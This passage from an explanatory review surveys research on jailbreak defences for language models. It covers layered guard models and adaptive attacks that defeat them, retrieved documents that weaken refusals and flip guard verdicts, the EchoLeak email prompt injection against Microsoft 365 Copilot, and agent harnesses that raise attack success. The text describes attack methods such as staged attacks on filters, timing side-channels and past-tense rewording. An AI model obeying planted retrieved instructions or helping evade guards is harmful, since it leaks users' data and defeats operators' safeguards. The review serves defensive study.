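The layers worked well on both models. On Gemini, most of the attacks that still succeeded against the two input guards alone used ReNeLLM, which worked on 57% of requests. Most of those that succeeded against the two larger combinations used SequentialBreak, which worked on 13% and 16.5% of requests. On GPT-5.4-mini, the four guards cut the average attack success rate from 28.1% to 0.3%. The paper reports this as a reduction of only 92.3% because its measure gives equal weight to the percentage reduction for each attack method, including the 75% reduction for DSN, whose success rate fell from 2% to 0.5%.

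Models with these defences refused up to 8% of the harmless borderline prompts (20 of 250), while those without them refused none. Luo and Han describe the wrongly refused prompts as extreme cases, such as a question about a fictional character's credit card details. Ordinary users would rarely send such prompts, so the rate in normal use should be lower.

Counting refusals of borderline prompts also misses some of the guards' drawbacks. The two input guards in the second row refused only three of the 250 prompts, but they lowered the quality score for ordinary instructions by 6% on GPT-5.4-mini and 10% on Gemini. The four guards in the third row lowered it by only about 2%. WildGuard probably caused the larger drops, since it had a similar effect when Luo and Han tested it alone as an input guard. More guards also need more computing power. The four guards have about 35 billion parameters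 in total and added half a second to an average answer. The largest combination added about two seconds.

### Attackers who adapt to the layers

The main objection to these results is that Luo and Han chose the attacks by their success on undefended models. An attack that does moderately well against an undefended model but is very good at avoiding guards would not have reached the later tests. The repeated queries don't solve this problem, because the attacker never used a guard's response to improve the next attempt. Luo and Han reply that choosing attacks to defeat particular guards would have introduced a different bias, and that testing every attack against every defence would have cost too much. Both points are reasonable, but the 94.6% still only measures protection against a fixed set of known attacks.

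Tests that use a fixed set of attacks have often made defences look stronger than they are. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted automated attacks to each defence and ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. They succeeded 96% to 98% of the time against RPO, one of the optimised prompt additions in the CASCADE tests.

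Four of the 12 defences were separate detectors, which Nasr and colleagues tested against prompt injections. The ASR was above 90% for three of them, including PromptGuard, and 71% for the fourth. All three combinations in the table above include a version of PromptGuard. However, the attacker received each detector's confidence score, which a real service could keep secret. The researchers also assumed that attackers had a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Their figures are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary users would succeed.

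Nasr and colleagues state that stacking detectors doesn't solve the problem and that their attacks also got past combined guardrails. But their main experiments tested each defence separately, so they don't measure how much harder a combination is to defeat.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a seven-layer stack on Vicuna, using attacks adapted to each defence. Without any defence, 74% of attacks succeeded. A guard model with 8 billion parameters reduced this to 3%, and a method that votes over altered copies of the prompt reduced it to 65%. The other five layers had no clear effect. One of them, a filter for improbable text, blocked every prompt that carried an optimised string but none of the fluent prompts from this attack. Nearly all the protection came from the guard model, which was less reliable than the 3% suggests. It let through 19% of a second attack, in which a model rewrote its own prompts,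 even though that attack used only about a thirtieth of the first attack's search budget.

The researchers also used tests of the separate layers to estimate how the full stack would perform. In every comparison that was precise enough to be useful, the assembled stack let through more attacks than estimated. It also refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with an estimated 60%. No sensible operator would accept that rate, so the stack does not represent a commercial system, but it does show the risk of adding layers without testing them together.

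Alotaibi and Ahmed found no pair of layers whose failures were clearly more correlated than those of two runs of the same attack on the undefended model. But most of the layers blocked almost nothing, so attacking them was much the same as attacking the undefended model. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether layers miss the same attacks, and it can't show how often two effective layers would fail together.

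*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on adaptive attacks against a layered pipeline. On a set of weapons-related requests, the researchers' own pipeline stopped every attempt by established attacks, but an attack designed to defeat it in stages succeeded in 71% of attempts.

That pipeline had an advantage over commercial ones because the researchers let its filters wrongly block up to 15% of harmless requests. But its models were probably much smaller than those in commercial use, and it lacked the extensive training data behind Anthropic's weapons filters.

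### What defenders can do

The 71% result depended on the attacker knowing whether the input filter, the model or the output filter had refused. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend that every refusal have the same format and take the same time. An input filter can refuse before the model has written anything, so a very fast refusal may reveal which layer was responsible. Hiding this information won't stop every attack. An attack developed on one system still succeeded 33% of the time on another that the researchers couldn't access while developing it. The two tests also differed in other ways, so the drop from 71% to 33% can't be attributed entirely to hiding which layer refused.

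McKenzie and colleagues also advise developers to keep their filter models separate from publicly available ones. If a filter is a public model, an attacker can practise on a private copy as often as necessary without the operator noticing. Most of the guards in the CASCADE tests have this weakness because anyone can download them.

An operator can also limit how much an attacker learns from repeated attempts. Luo and Han note that some providers apply stricter filters to accounts with repeated violations. This should make long automated searches for jailbreaks harder, although an attacker with many accounts could spread the attempts across them.

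An operator choosing layers should measure what each candidate catches that the existing layers miss, because a layer's score in isolation can be a poor guide. The final test has to be run on the assembled system, with attackers who know how it works. Nasr and colleagues recommend using human attackers as well as automated attacks. On a selected set of cases, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively found a successful attack in every case.

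## What retrieval does to refusals and to filters

Retrieved documents can change whether a model refuses a harmful request. If a guard model also receives them, they can change its verdict too.

### How documents reach the prompt

Before the employee from the earlier example asks how much leave she can carry into next year, the system has already split the company handbook into passages. An *embedding model* has turned each passage into a list of numbers called a vector, and the system has stored the vectors in an index. When she asks her question, the same model turns it into a vector, and the system scores each passage by how closely its vector matches the question's.

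Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, describe two common scores, the dot product and cosine similarity. For a question vector e_q and a passage vector e_d, cosine similarity is

similarity = (e_q · e_d) / (|e_q| × |e_d|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Suppose each vector had only two numbers and the question's vector was (3, 4). A passage about leave at (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, and a passage about parking at (5, 0) would score 15/25, or 0.6, so the leave passage would rank first. Real vectors have many more numbers. Contriever, an embedding model from Meta that appears in several of the studies below, produces 768 for each text.

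An older method, keyword retrieval, compares words instead of vectors. Its standard formula, BM25, scores a passage higher if it contains more of the question's words, and rare words count for more than common ones.

With either method, a template combines the highest-scoring passages (often five) with the question and an instruction, typically to answer using only the documents.

### Three possible reasons for weaker refusals

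Operators usually add retrieval to make answers more accurate. There are three reasons it might also make a model more dangerous, even when the documents come from a trusted collection.

- The documents may contain the harmful answer, so the model only has to find and summarise it.
- Text on a related subject may shift the model's behaviour even if it doesn't contain the answer. Summarising an encyclopedia article is an ordinary task, and refusal training may not have covered harmful requests in that form.
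- A long prompt may weaken refusals by itself, because refusal training mostly used short exchanges.

The remedy depends on why retrieval makes harmful answers more likely. If the documents supply the answer, an operator can remove the dangerous ones. That won't help if text merely related to the request weakens refusals. If the length of the retrieved text is the only cause, even harmless documents, such as gardening articles, would be a risk.

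### Unsafe answers from safe documents

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, sent 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models with and without retrieval. They used no jailbreaks. For retrieval, BM25 selected the five best matches from about 20 million paragraphs of English Wikipedia. Llama Guard 2 judged the answers. The researchers counted a retrieved passage as unsafe only if both Llama Guard 2 and Llama-3-70B labelled it unsafe.

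Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without retrieval and 9.2% with it. For 94.7% of the questions, all five retrieved passages were safe, and the model gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of these. For the other 5.3%, which had at least one unsafe passage, it gave unsafe answers to 31.5%. Questions with only safe passages still accounted for about 82% of the unsafe answers with retrieval, because they were much more common.

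| Model | No retrieval (% unsafe) | Safe passages only (% unsafe) | At least one unsafe passage (% unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |

Eight of the 11 models became markedly less safe. Zephyr changed little with safe passages because it already answered many harmful questions. Gemma-7B seemed to become safer, but it also refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved passages, so its low rate of unsafe answers probably reflects an inability to use the documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most robust, although its rate also rose. All these models date from 2023 or 2024, so the figures are better evidence of a general weakness than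 of how current products behave.

An and colleagues found two patterns in the unsafe answers that the model gave after receiving safe passages. Sometimes it put harmless information to a harmful use, as when it turned a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added harmful details from its training, despite an instruction to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that relevant documents make a topic appear acceptable, and that once the model starts answering, it draws on all of its training as well as the documents.

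A single passage was enough to change the models' behaviour, and additional passages raised the unsafe rate further. The researchers conclude that longer contexts increase the risk. But every additional passage was related to the question, so this test can't separate the effect of length from that of topic.

The 7.9% is also somewhat uncertain because some passages labeled "safe" may have been harmful. A passage containing a harmful answer counted as safe if only one of the two judges flagged it. An and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found the rule effective, but they acknowledge that Llama Guard is less accurate on documents than on answers. The judge of the answers may also have made errors, because an encyclopedic summary of a dangerous subject is harder to label correctly than a short refusal, and retrieval produces more of those summaries.

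### Choosing the documents by hand

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, ran a more controlled test. They removed the retriever and chose the Wikipedia documents themselves. Each of five open models received 346 harmful questions under four conditions:

- no documents;
- one document that contained at least part of the answer;
- documents on the same topic that did not contain the answer, usually three;
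- unrelated documents on harmless subjects such as birds or gardens, also usually three.

Another model checked that the documents in the second condition supported an answer and that those in the third did not, which is a stricter test than checking whether a document looks safe.

The researchers measured two things, but the table shows only *accuracy*, the share of answers that conveyed the specific harmful information in a reference answer. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each answer did so.

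| Model | No documents (% accurate) | Document with the answer (% accurate) | On-topic documents (% accurate) | Unrelated documents (% accurate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

*Judged harm* is the share of answers that at least two of three guard models flagged as unsafe. It was lower than accuracy, partly because the guards did not flag accurate answers that described historical events or carried an educational disclaimer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser think the guards should have flagged many of these. So the 90.7% for Ministral is not its rate of harmful answers, and judged harm may understate that rate.

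Judged harm was highest for all five models when a document held the answer, and lowest when the documents were unrelated. With on-topic documents, the rates for Gemma, Llama and Ministral were roughly the same as without documents, or lower. Phi's rate was slightly higher, though still very low, and Qwen's was clearly higher.

The best-supported explanation is therefore that the documents supply the answer. The effect was large and appeared in every model. Related text can also weaken refusals, but only in some models. For example, Qwen refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents. With on-topic documents, it replied that they lacked the information and then listed steps from its training. With unrelated documents, it replied only that the information was missing. This matches what An and colleagues observed in older models.

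The results don't support the idea that prompt length alone weakens refusals. The condition with the most harm used one document, and the condition with the least harm usually used three. However, the unrelated documents were sometimes very short. In the one record the paper prints in detail, they total about 8,300 characters, compared with about 33,900 for the on-topic documents. Unrelated text of equal length would have been a better control, and much longer prompts could still weaken refusals.

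The instructions also differed. The models were told to use their own knowledge when they had no documents, and only the documents when they had them. The three document conditions can be compared fairly with one another because they shared an instruction, but comparing any of them with the no-document condition changes both the documents and the instruction. The study by An and colleagues has the same problem, although its results were nearly the same when models could combine the passages with their own knowledge.

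The stricter check on documents may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies, because some passages in the earlier study may have contained partial answers. An and colleagues found a large rise with safe passages in Llama-3-8B, whereas Llama-3.1-8B stayed near its baseline with on-topic documents. The studies also used different versions of the model, different questions and different judges, so the cause remains uncertain. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also cite a study of web-searching agents by Yu and colleagues, which found that the weakening depended little on the retrieved text, but an agent's software changes other things besides the documents.

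### What low harm with unrelated documents means

Unrelated documents did not make the models better at recognising harm. In many refusals, the models only said that the documents lacked the information. For example, Phi cited safety when it refused a question about causing fatal car accidents with no documents supplied. When it was given documents about gardening, it replied that they did not mention the subject. Both answers are safe, but the second does not show that Phi would refuse if a later search found a document containing the information.

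A model's safety without retrieval also doesn't reliably predict its safety with retrieval. Qwen was the third safest model without documents but the least safe when a document held the answer. Phi and Llama, however, were the two safest in both settings, which supports An and colleagues' conclusion that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it.

Among the five models tested, those that were better at answering harmless questions from documents tended to be worse at extracting harmful answers from them (a correlation of −0.70). Indira Saravanan and Fraser had expected models to be equally good at both. With only five models, a correlation that strong could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that capable models are necessarily less safe in this setting.

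The practical harm also depends on the collection. Wikipedia contained enough material for 987 harmful questions, so an operator can't assume that an ordinary reference work is free of dangerous answers. But a model that repeats a public article gives an attacker little that a search engine wouldn't. The paper uses this argument to justify releasing its benchmark, and it applies equally to the paper's results. The risk would be greater with a private collection of technical documents, or with a model that adds missing steps from its own knowledge, as Qwen did.

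### Jailbreaks made for the raw model

Retrieval can weaken a jailbreak even though it makes plain requests more dangerous. An and colleagues tested two automated attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, which add an optimised string to the end of a harmful request, unreadable in GCG's case and readable in AutoDAN's. For each of two models, they ran each attack five times on each of 50 questions that the model had refused both with and without retrieval.

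Both attacks often succeeded with strings optimised on Llama-3-8B without retrieval. Most attempts failed once retrieved passages were added, however many there were. AutoDAN's readable strings transferred slightly better. Results for Mistral-7B were similar, but the success rate fell less.

The researchers then optimised the strings with five passages already in the prompt. Success was high as long as those passages stayed the same. In a working system, however, the retriever searches with the whole request, including the added string. The string changed which passages the retriever returned, and success fell again because the attack was not optimised for the new prompt.

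This protection may not last, because it depends on the model receiving a different prompt from the one the attacker prepared for. An and colleagues suggest that an attacker could optimise one string across many sets of passages, or choose strings that leave the search results unchanged. Poems and role-plays depend less on exact wording, so they may also lose less of their effectiveness when other text surrounds them.

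### Guard models that receive retrieved text

Some operators send a guard model the whole prompt, including the retrieved passages. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested whether the passages change its verdict. They used three versions of Llama Guard and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which they instructed to act as guards. Each guard checked 6,795 harmful requests twice, once alone and once with five Wikipedia passages. The passages did not change what the user was requesting, so the verdicts should have stayed the same. The measure was the *flip rate*:

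flip rate = number of verdicts that changed / number of cases

Adding retrieved passages to a request flipped a guard's verdict 10.9% of the time on average, with rates for individual guards ranging from 3% to 24%. On average, 72% of the flips were harmful requests that the guard caught without passages but missed with them. Llama Guard 4's verdicts flipped most often, and about 90% of those flips were in that direction, so the passages made it newly miss roughly 22% of all the requests and newly catch only about 2%.

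To test output checks, She and colleagues collected about 54,000 answers from eight models. They kept each answer fixed and varied only whether the guard also received the retrieved passages. An average of 8.4% of verdicts flipped. They labelled 150 of these flips by hand and found that 64% replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one, often because the guard no longer flagged harmful content. GPT-oss-20B had the second-lowest flip rate on requests but the highest on answers, so a guard's stability when checking requests is a poor guide to its stability when checking answers.

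Retrieved passages seem to make guards more lenient. With 1,569 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the passages flipped about 14% of the input verdicts, and around two thirds of those flips corrected a false alarm. She et al. suggest that guards associate neutral, informative text with safe content. A stricter threshold wouldn't fully compensate for this, because the other third of the flips created new false alarms.

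One passage was enough to cause much of the effect, as with the models themselves. But unrelated passages did not reliably help the guards, because they lowered the flip rate on requests for three and raised it for two. A search that returns irrelevant text may therefore give a model nothing harmful to summarise and still cause its filter to miss the request.

When She and colleagues replaced BM25 keyword retrieval with Contriever, fewer verdicts flipped, but a substantial number still did. Two attempted fixes had small effects. More reasoning reduced GPT-oss-120B's flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 on answers, while the smaller gpt-oss model used up its token allowance before giving a verdict in about 20% of cases. Telling the guards to ignore the documents lowered the flip rate for three of the five on requests and for all five on answers. But for four of the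 five on requests, a larger share of the remaining flips changed a right verdict to a wrong one.

An input guard that receives only the user's message avoids this problem, but the operator then has to check the retrieved documents separately. The choice is harder for exchange classifiers, which need the conversation to recognise a coded answer. Operators could give them the conversation without the documents, but She et al. did not test this on coded answers.

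The same retrieved passages can make both the guard and the model more likely to fail, but these flip rates don't measure how much the attack success rate changes.

### Unusual phrasing and the retriever

No published test seems to have measured what a retriever returns for harmful requests written in verse, code or cipher. The closest evidence comes from harmless questions reworded in ordinary ways.

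Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Style*, rewrote questions from four collections to make them less formal, harder to read or more polite. They also added typing errors and translated questions into Afrikaans and back. They then measured how well the top five retrieved passages covered the correct answer. This score fell by an average of 16.7% with Contriever and 13.3% with a newer embedding model, ModernBERT. Informal rewrites of search-engine questions caused the largest drop, reducing Contriever's score by 40%, from 0.25 to about 0.15. Extra politeness had the smallest effect.

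The right passages often stayed on the list but moved down it. Typing errors cut Contriever's score by 22% for the top five passages but by 12% for the top 100. Retrieval also made the systems' answers more sensitive to phrasing. On one collection, rewording reduced the models' accuracy by 23% with retrieval and by 11% without it.

Newer embedding models tolerate typing errors better but still have trouble with changes in wording. When Li and colleagues replaced one word with a synonym in search queries that averaged six words, the quality of the results fell by 22% to 27%. Paraphrasing the queries reduced it by 13% to 20%. On a collection whose questions averaged 17.6 words, paraphrasing reduced it by only about 3%. The researchers suggest that longer questions give the retriever more words to match. Length may help less with a poem, because many of its words belong to its imagery rather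 than its subject.

*What the Query Remembers* (2026) tested searches for Classical Arabic poems, an analogous case in which the verse is in the documents instead of the query. BM25 scored 0.75 when the queries included some of a poem's wording, but 0.39 when they described its meaning abstractly. Indexing a plain explanation of each verse instead of the verse itself raised scores on abstract queries by up to 37 percentage points. Figurative language is hard to match by meaning, and restating it plainly can remove much of the difficulty.

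Presumably, a harmful request in verse would often retrieve passages about its imagery, and a Base64 string would match almost nothing useful. The model would then receive mostly irrelevant text, the condition with the least harm in the tests by Indira Saravanan and Fraser. If so, retrieval would be less dangerous for disguised requests than for plain ones.

This inference may not hold, because the requests in those tests were plainly worded and the models were told to use only the documents. A model that may also use its own knowledge could ignore the irrelevant passages and answer the poem as the raw model would. The passages could still mislead a guard model.

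Many systems also add steps to improve the search before they answer. One technique, HyDE, has a language model write a hypothetical answer and searches with that instead of the question. Another, reranking, uses a second model to re-sort the retrieved passages. In tests by Cao and colleagues, HyDE improved ModernBERT's results on most kinds of reworded questions by only 2.6% on average, and made them 11% worse on questions translated into another language and back. Reranking improved results on reworded questions by 16.6%. A step that turned a poem into plain prose could help the retriever find a document with the harmful answer, but it could also make the request easier for a filter to recognise if the operator checked it at that point.

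### Keeping the question from the answering model

Retrieval also allows a defence that a chatbot without documents couldn't use. *Highlight & Summarize* (Cherubin and Paverd, 2025) divides the work between two components. The *highlighter* receives the user's question and selects relevant passages from the documents. The *summariser*, a language model that writes the answer, receives only those passages. A jailbreak in the question can't reach the summariser directly, whether it is in prose, verse or cipher.

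The highlighter can be a language model, so a jailbreak might still affect it. Ordinary software therefore checks that each selected passage appears word for word in the documents and contains at least a set number of words. The minimum length is meant to stop an attacker from assembling a new message out of isolated words.

Cherubin and Paverd also prove a limit on the attacker's control. For any one input, the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, so at most 1/β of them can each have a probability of β or more. If P is the set of possible inputs, the number of outputs that an attacker can obtain with at least that probability is at most

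|P| / β

If the highlighter can select one continuous passage from a document of 1,000 tokens, it has 1,000 × 1,001 / 2, or 500,500, passages to choose from. If β is 0.5, an attacker can reliably obtain at most about a million different outputs. By comparison, ten tokens chosen freely from a vocabulary of 100,000 give 10^50 possible inputs.

The design limits the number of outputs but not how harmful they can be. It assumes that the operator has inspected every document, which is realistic for a company's FAQ but not for all of Wikipedia. If a document contains a harmful answer, the highlighter can select it. The summariser may then be less likely to refuse, because it does not receive the question, which would reveal the user's purpose. The design therefore addresses jailbreaks in the question but not the main cause of harm in RAG-Safety-Bench.

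Cherubin and Paverd of Microsoft report that the design stopped every attack in a large collection of attacks that had not been adapted to it. The minimum length also stopped most of the attacks they adapted to the design. The best version was about as accurate as ordinary retrieval, scoring 95% against 94% on one set of questions and 89% against 86% on another. The design suits a system that only answers questions from documents, but would not work for an assistant that also writes or edits the user's own text.

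### Instructions from a third party

In all these cases, the possible attacker is the user, but in indirect prompt injection a third party writes the hostile text and the user is usually the victim. According to *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the model may treat retrieved documents as trusted, so instructions hidden in them can override the operator's instructions, change the answer or trigger tools without permission.

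The attacker first has to get the text retrieved. Li and colleagues tested this by adding 10 or 50 hostile documents to collections of millions. With full access to the embedding model, an attacker could optimise documents to rank highly for many questions, although this worked less well on newer embedding models than on older ones. Documents optimised on a different embedding model were largely ineffective. The tests measured whether the documents appeared in the top 20 results, not whether a model followed them. An attacker who knows what a person is likely to search for may not need optimisation, because an ordinary message on the same subject could match well.

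EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files to answer an employee's questions. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed that an outsider could exploit the flaw by sending an employee an email with instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked a question that caused Copilot to retrieve the email, those instructions could make it send confidential information to the attacker. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) on its own servers and said that it knew of no affected customers.

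Refusal training offers little protection in such a case, because the employee's question is harmless and Copilot is meant to retrieve and repeat company information. The harm comes from where the information goes. An attack success rate for harmful requests would not measure this kind of failure, so a system could score well on that test and still leak information.

*Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* recommends separating instructions from retrieved content, filtering inputs and outputs, and checking the answer afterwards. It warns that none of these is enough alone, because collections keep taking in new outside text. Cherubin and Paverd's design assumes that the documents are trustworthy, so it doesn't protect against hostile ones. They point instead to CaMeL and FIDES, designs that place fixed limits on what hostile documents can cause a system to do.

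## What an agent harness does to a model's refusals

While retrieval adds documents to a prompt, an agent harness can change nearly everything else the model receives, and it also controls what happens after each reply. This can change the model's refusals even though its weights stay the same. In most published comparisons, the model gives harmful help more often inside a harness than on its own. But the effect ranges from very large to none, and sometimes a harness makes harmful answers rarer.

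### What changes while the weights stay the same

A chatbot usually answers a request in one pass, while an agent works in a loop. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides this loop into eight stages. The system takes in the request, retrieves information, reasons, plans, chooses an action, carries it out, reads the result and reviews its own work. Simple agents skip some stages, and many agents repeat some before they finish.

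Suppose the employee from the earlier example asks the company assistant to book her Monday off. As a chatbot, the model would receive a short general instruction and her sentence. A harness may add long system instructions that list the tools and how to format calls to them, and it may give the model a role, such as planner or writing assistant. It may also restate her request as a task ("Create a leave entry for Monday") and put it in the system instructions, where the model normally finds the operator's rules. After each step, the harness adds the action and its result to the context and calls the model again, so her original words make up a shrinking share of it.

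All this differs from the short conversations that refusal training mostly used. A harness may therefore make a model less likely to refuse a plainly worded harmful request, much as verse or code does, by putting the request in a form that the training didn't cover. That would be another case of the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described. A harness could also make refusal more likely, because an operator can put safety rules in the system instructions and a model that works in many steps has many chances to refuse.

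### Chatbots and agents in 2024

In October 2024, Kumar, Lau and colleagues made one of the first comparisons, testing agents that operate a web browser. Shahriar and colleagues cite their work among several studies in which putting a model inside agent software made it significantly more vulnerable.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024), published in the same month, contains 110 harmful agent tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment. The agents work with imitation tools, such as a fake email program, so a completed task harms nobody. The researchers also wrote similar requests that a chatbot could answer without tools. GPT-4o refused 73% of the chat requests but only 50% of the agent tasks. Three Claude models each had refusal rates about 7 percentage points lower as agents, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet going from 95.5% to 88.6%.

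The gap for the Claude models is weak evidence by itself. The paper mentions 76 tasks, but its percentages fit a set of 44, so a 7-point gap would be only three tasks. The chat and agent requests were also similar but not identical. With a jailbreak template adapted to tool use, the gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much larger, with 73% refusals in chat and 30% as an agent. Claude 3 Haiku, however, refused more often as an agent than in chat.

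Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that developers may have concentrated refusal training on chat. They also found that jailbroken agents still worked competently. Under the template, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82% on the harmful tasks it didn't refuse, the same as on harmless versions of the tasks. The template therefore caused almost none of the loss of ability that some disguises cause in chat.

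### Five scientific agents and four models

Lee and colleagues sent the same requests to a raw model and to that model inside a harness. They tested five scientific harnesses. CACTUS and ChemToolAgent connect a model to chemistry tools, STELLA and Biomni are agents for biomedical research, and DrugAgent divides drug-discovery programming among several roles, each filled by a model. The four models, all from OpenAI, were GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6-Luna.

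The 50 requests asked for chemical changes that would make a compound more dangerous. The researchers sent them in four ways: directly, with a scientific role-play, in the past tense, and through PAIR, the automated attack that rewrites a request in response to the target's answers. For the first three, they sampled three answers per request and counted a success if any was harmful. Each request accounts for 2 percentage points of the success rate, so a change of 2 or 4 points may be due to chance.

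The table shows the ASR for direct requests, in per cent.

| System | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 2 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| CACTUS | 4 | 8 | 14 | 2 |
| ChemToolAgent | 20 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Biomni | 24 | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| STELLA | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| DrugAgent | 72 | 50 | 28 | 4 |

GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer to one of the 50 requests on its own and to 36 of them in DrugAgent, a difference too large to be explained by chance. In STELLA, it did no worse than on its own. It explicitly refused 99% of direct requests on its own, 95% in STELLA and 19% in DrugAgent.

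GPT-5.5 judged every answer and no chemist checked them, so the 72% doesn't mean that 36 requests produced working chemistry. DrugAgent also made the models worse at science. On 50 difficult science questions from GPQA, GPT-5.2 scored 62% by itself and 28% in DrugAgent, so many of its harmful answers there may have been wrong. But a harness can also improve a model's answers while weakening its refusals. ChemToolAgent raised GPT-5.2's GPQA score to 68% and its direct ASR to 20%. Better answers don't always come with weaker refusals, though, since STELLA raised the GPQA score to 76% with no change in ASR.

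Another problem is that GPT-5.5 was both the judge and one of the models tested. It judged both the raw model and the harness, so any leniency towards its own answers should affect both results, though not necessarily equally.

### Why the adaptive attack gained so much

Under PAIR, the largest changes appeared in models that had seemed almost immune to the attack.

| System | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
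|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 56 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| CACTUS | 36 | 60 | 66 | 24 |
| ChemToolAgent | 76 | 60 | 42 | 26 |
| Biomni | 76 | 56 | 50 | 28 |
| STELLA | 62 | 54 | 50 | 30 |
| DrugAgent | 58 | 38 | 28 | 8 |

GPT-5.5's rate rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%. The increase occurred even in STELLA, which had looked safe with direct requests, so a test that used only direct requests would have missed it.

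The size of the rise depends on a surprisingly low starting point. Without a harness, PAIR succeeded on only 2% of requests to GPT-5.5, while Lee and colleagues got harmful answers to 26% by putting the requests in the past tense. PAIR adapts to each answer, so it should do better than one fixed rewording, but it was also weaker than the past tense on both Luna models without a harness. The researchers ran PAIR only once on each system because of the cost, so nobody knows how much these figures would vary between runs.

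A real attacker would use whichever approach worked best, so it is fairer to compare each system's highest ASR across the four conditions. For GPT-5.5, this rose from 26% for the raw model to between 52% and 60% in the harnesses, an increase of 26 to 34 points rather than 36 to 58. For GPT-6-Luna, it rose from 16% to between 18% and 30%. By this measure, the harness had a higher ASR than the raw model in 18 of the 20 combinations. The exceptions were GPT-5.2 in CACTUS, which fell from 56% to 36%, and GPT-5.6-Luna in DrugAgent, which stayed at 36%. The harnesses therefore usually made the models more vulnerable, but by less than the results for PAIR alone suggest.

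### Past-tense requests inside a harness

Putting a request in the past tense, a mild form of unusual phrasing, raised the attack success rate (ASR) on all four raw models, for instance from 2% to 16% on GPT-5.2 and from 10% to 36% on GPT-5.6-Luna. Inside the harnesses, it raised ASR in some cases and lowered it in others.

In CACTUS, past-tense requests became less successful on every model:

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
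|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model (%) | 16 | 26 | 36 | 16 |
| CACTUS (%) | 2 | 16 | 26 | 10 |

The fall for each model is only three to seven requests, but a fall in all four models is harder to dismiss. The cause is probably that CACTUS produced answers that were incomplete or beside the point, not that the models became more careful. Explicit refusals by GPT-5.2 dropped from 81% to 52% when it ran in CACTUS, even though it also helped less. The refusal rates of the other three models changed by 8 points or less. This protection could disappear if the developers improved CACTUS.

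In DrugAgent, GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 58% of past-tense requests and 72% of direct ones. Once a harness has removed most refusals, an attacker gains little from disguising a request and may do worse because the request is less clear. Unusual phrasing and a harness can therefore get past some of the same refusals, so their separate effects don't simply add up.

### Which part of the harness is responsible

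Lee and colleagues disabled parts of two harnesses and ran the adaptive attack. With GPT-5.5, STELLA's ASR was 54% as designed, 52% without its external tools and 56% without its memory. Biomni's was 56% with tools and 60% without. With GPT-6-Luna, the largest change was a fall from 28% to 22% when they disabled Biomni's tools. Tools and memory therefore seem to explain little of the rise from 2%. The test is inconclusive, however, because STELLA throughout kept its code interpreter, which it needs to produce an answer, and because removing one part of a harness can disrupt the others.

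An earlier experiment worked in the other direction, adding parts to a raw model until it became a web agent. In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and the agent software OpenHands. They sent each of ten harmful requests three times and had people check whether the system refused clearly and stopped.

GPT-4o alone refused all 30 times. When the researchers also put the user's goal in the system instructions, clear refusals fell to 93%. Having the model choose its actions one step at a time reduced them to 73%, compared with 83% when it planned all the steps at once. Adding the *event stream*, the running record of actions and web pages, lowered them to 53%. The step-by-step format had no effect when the goal appeared only in the user's message, so the parts interact in a way that can't be found by testing each one alone.

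Some of these steps are very small. The first lowers refusals by only two out of 30, and the 30 responses are not independent because they include three for each of ten requests. The overall drop from 30 refusals to 16 is much harder to attribute to chance, but ten requests are too few to show how much each part contributes.

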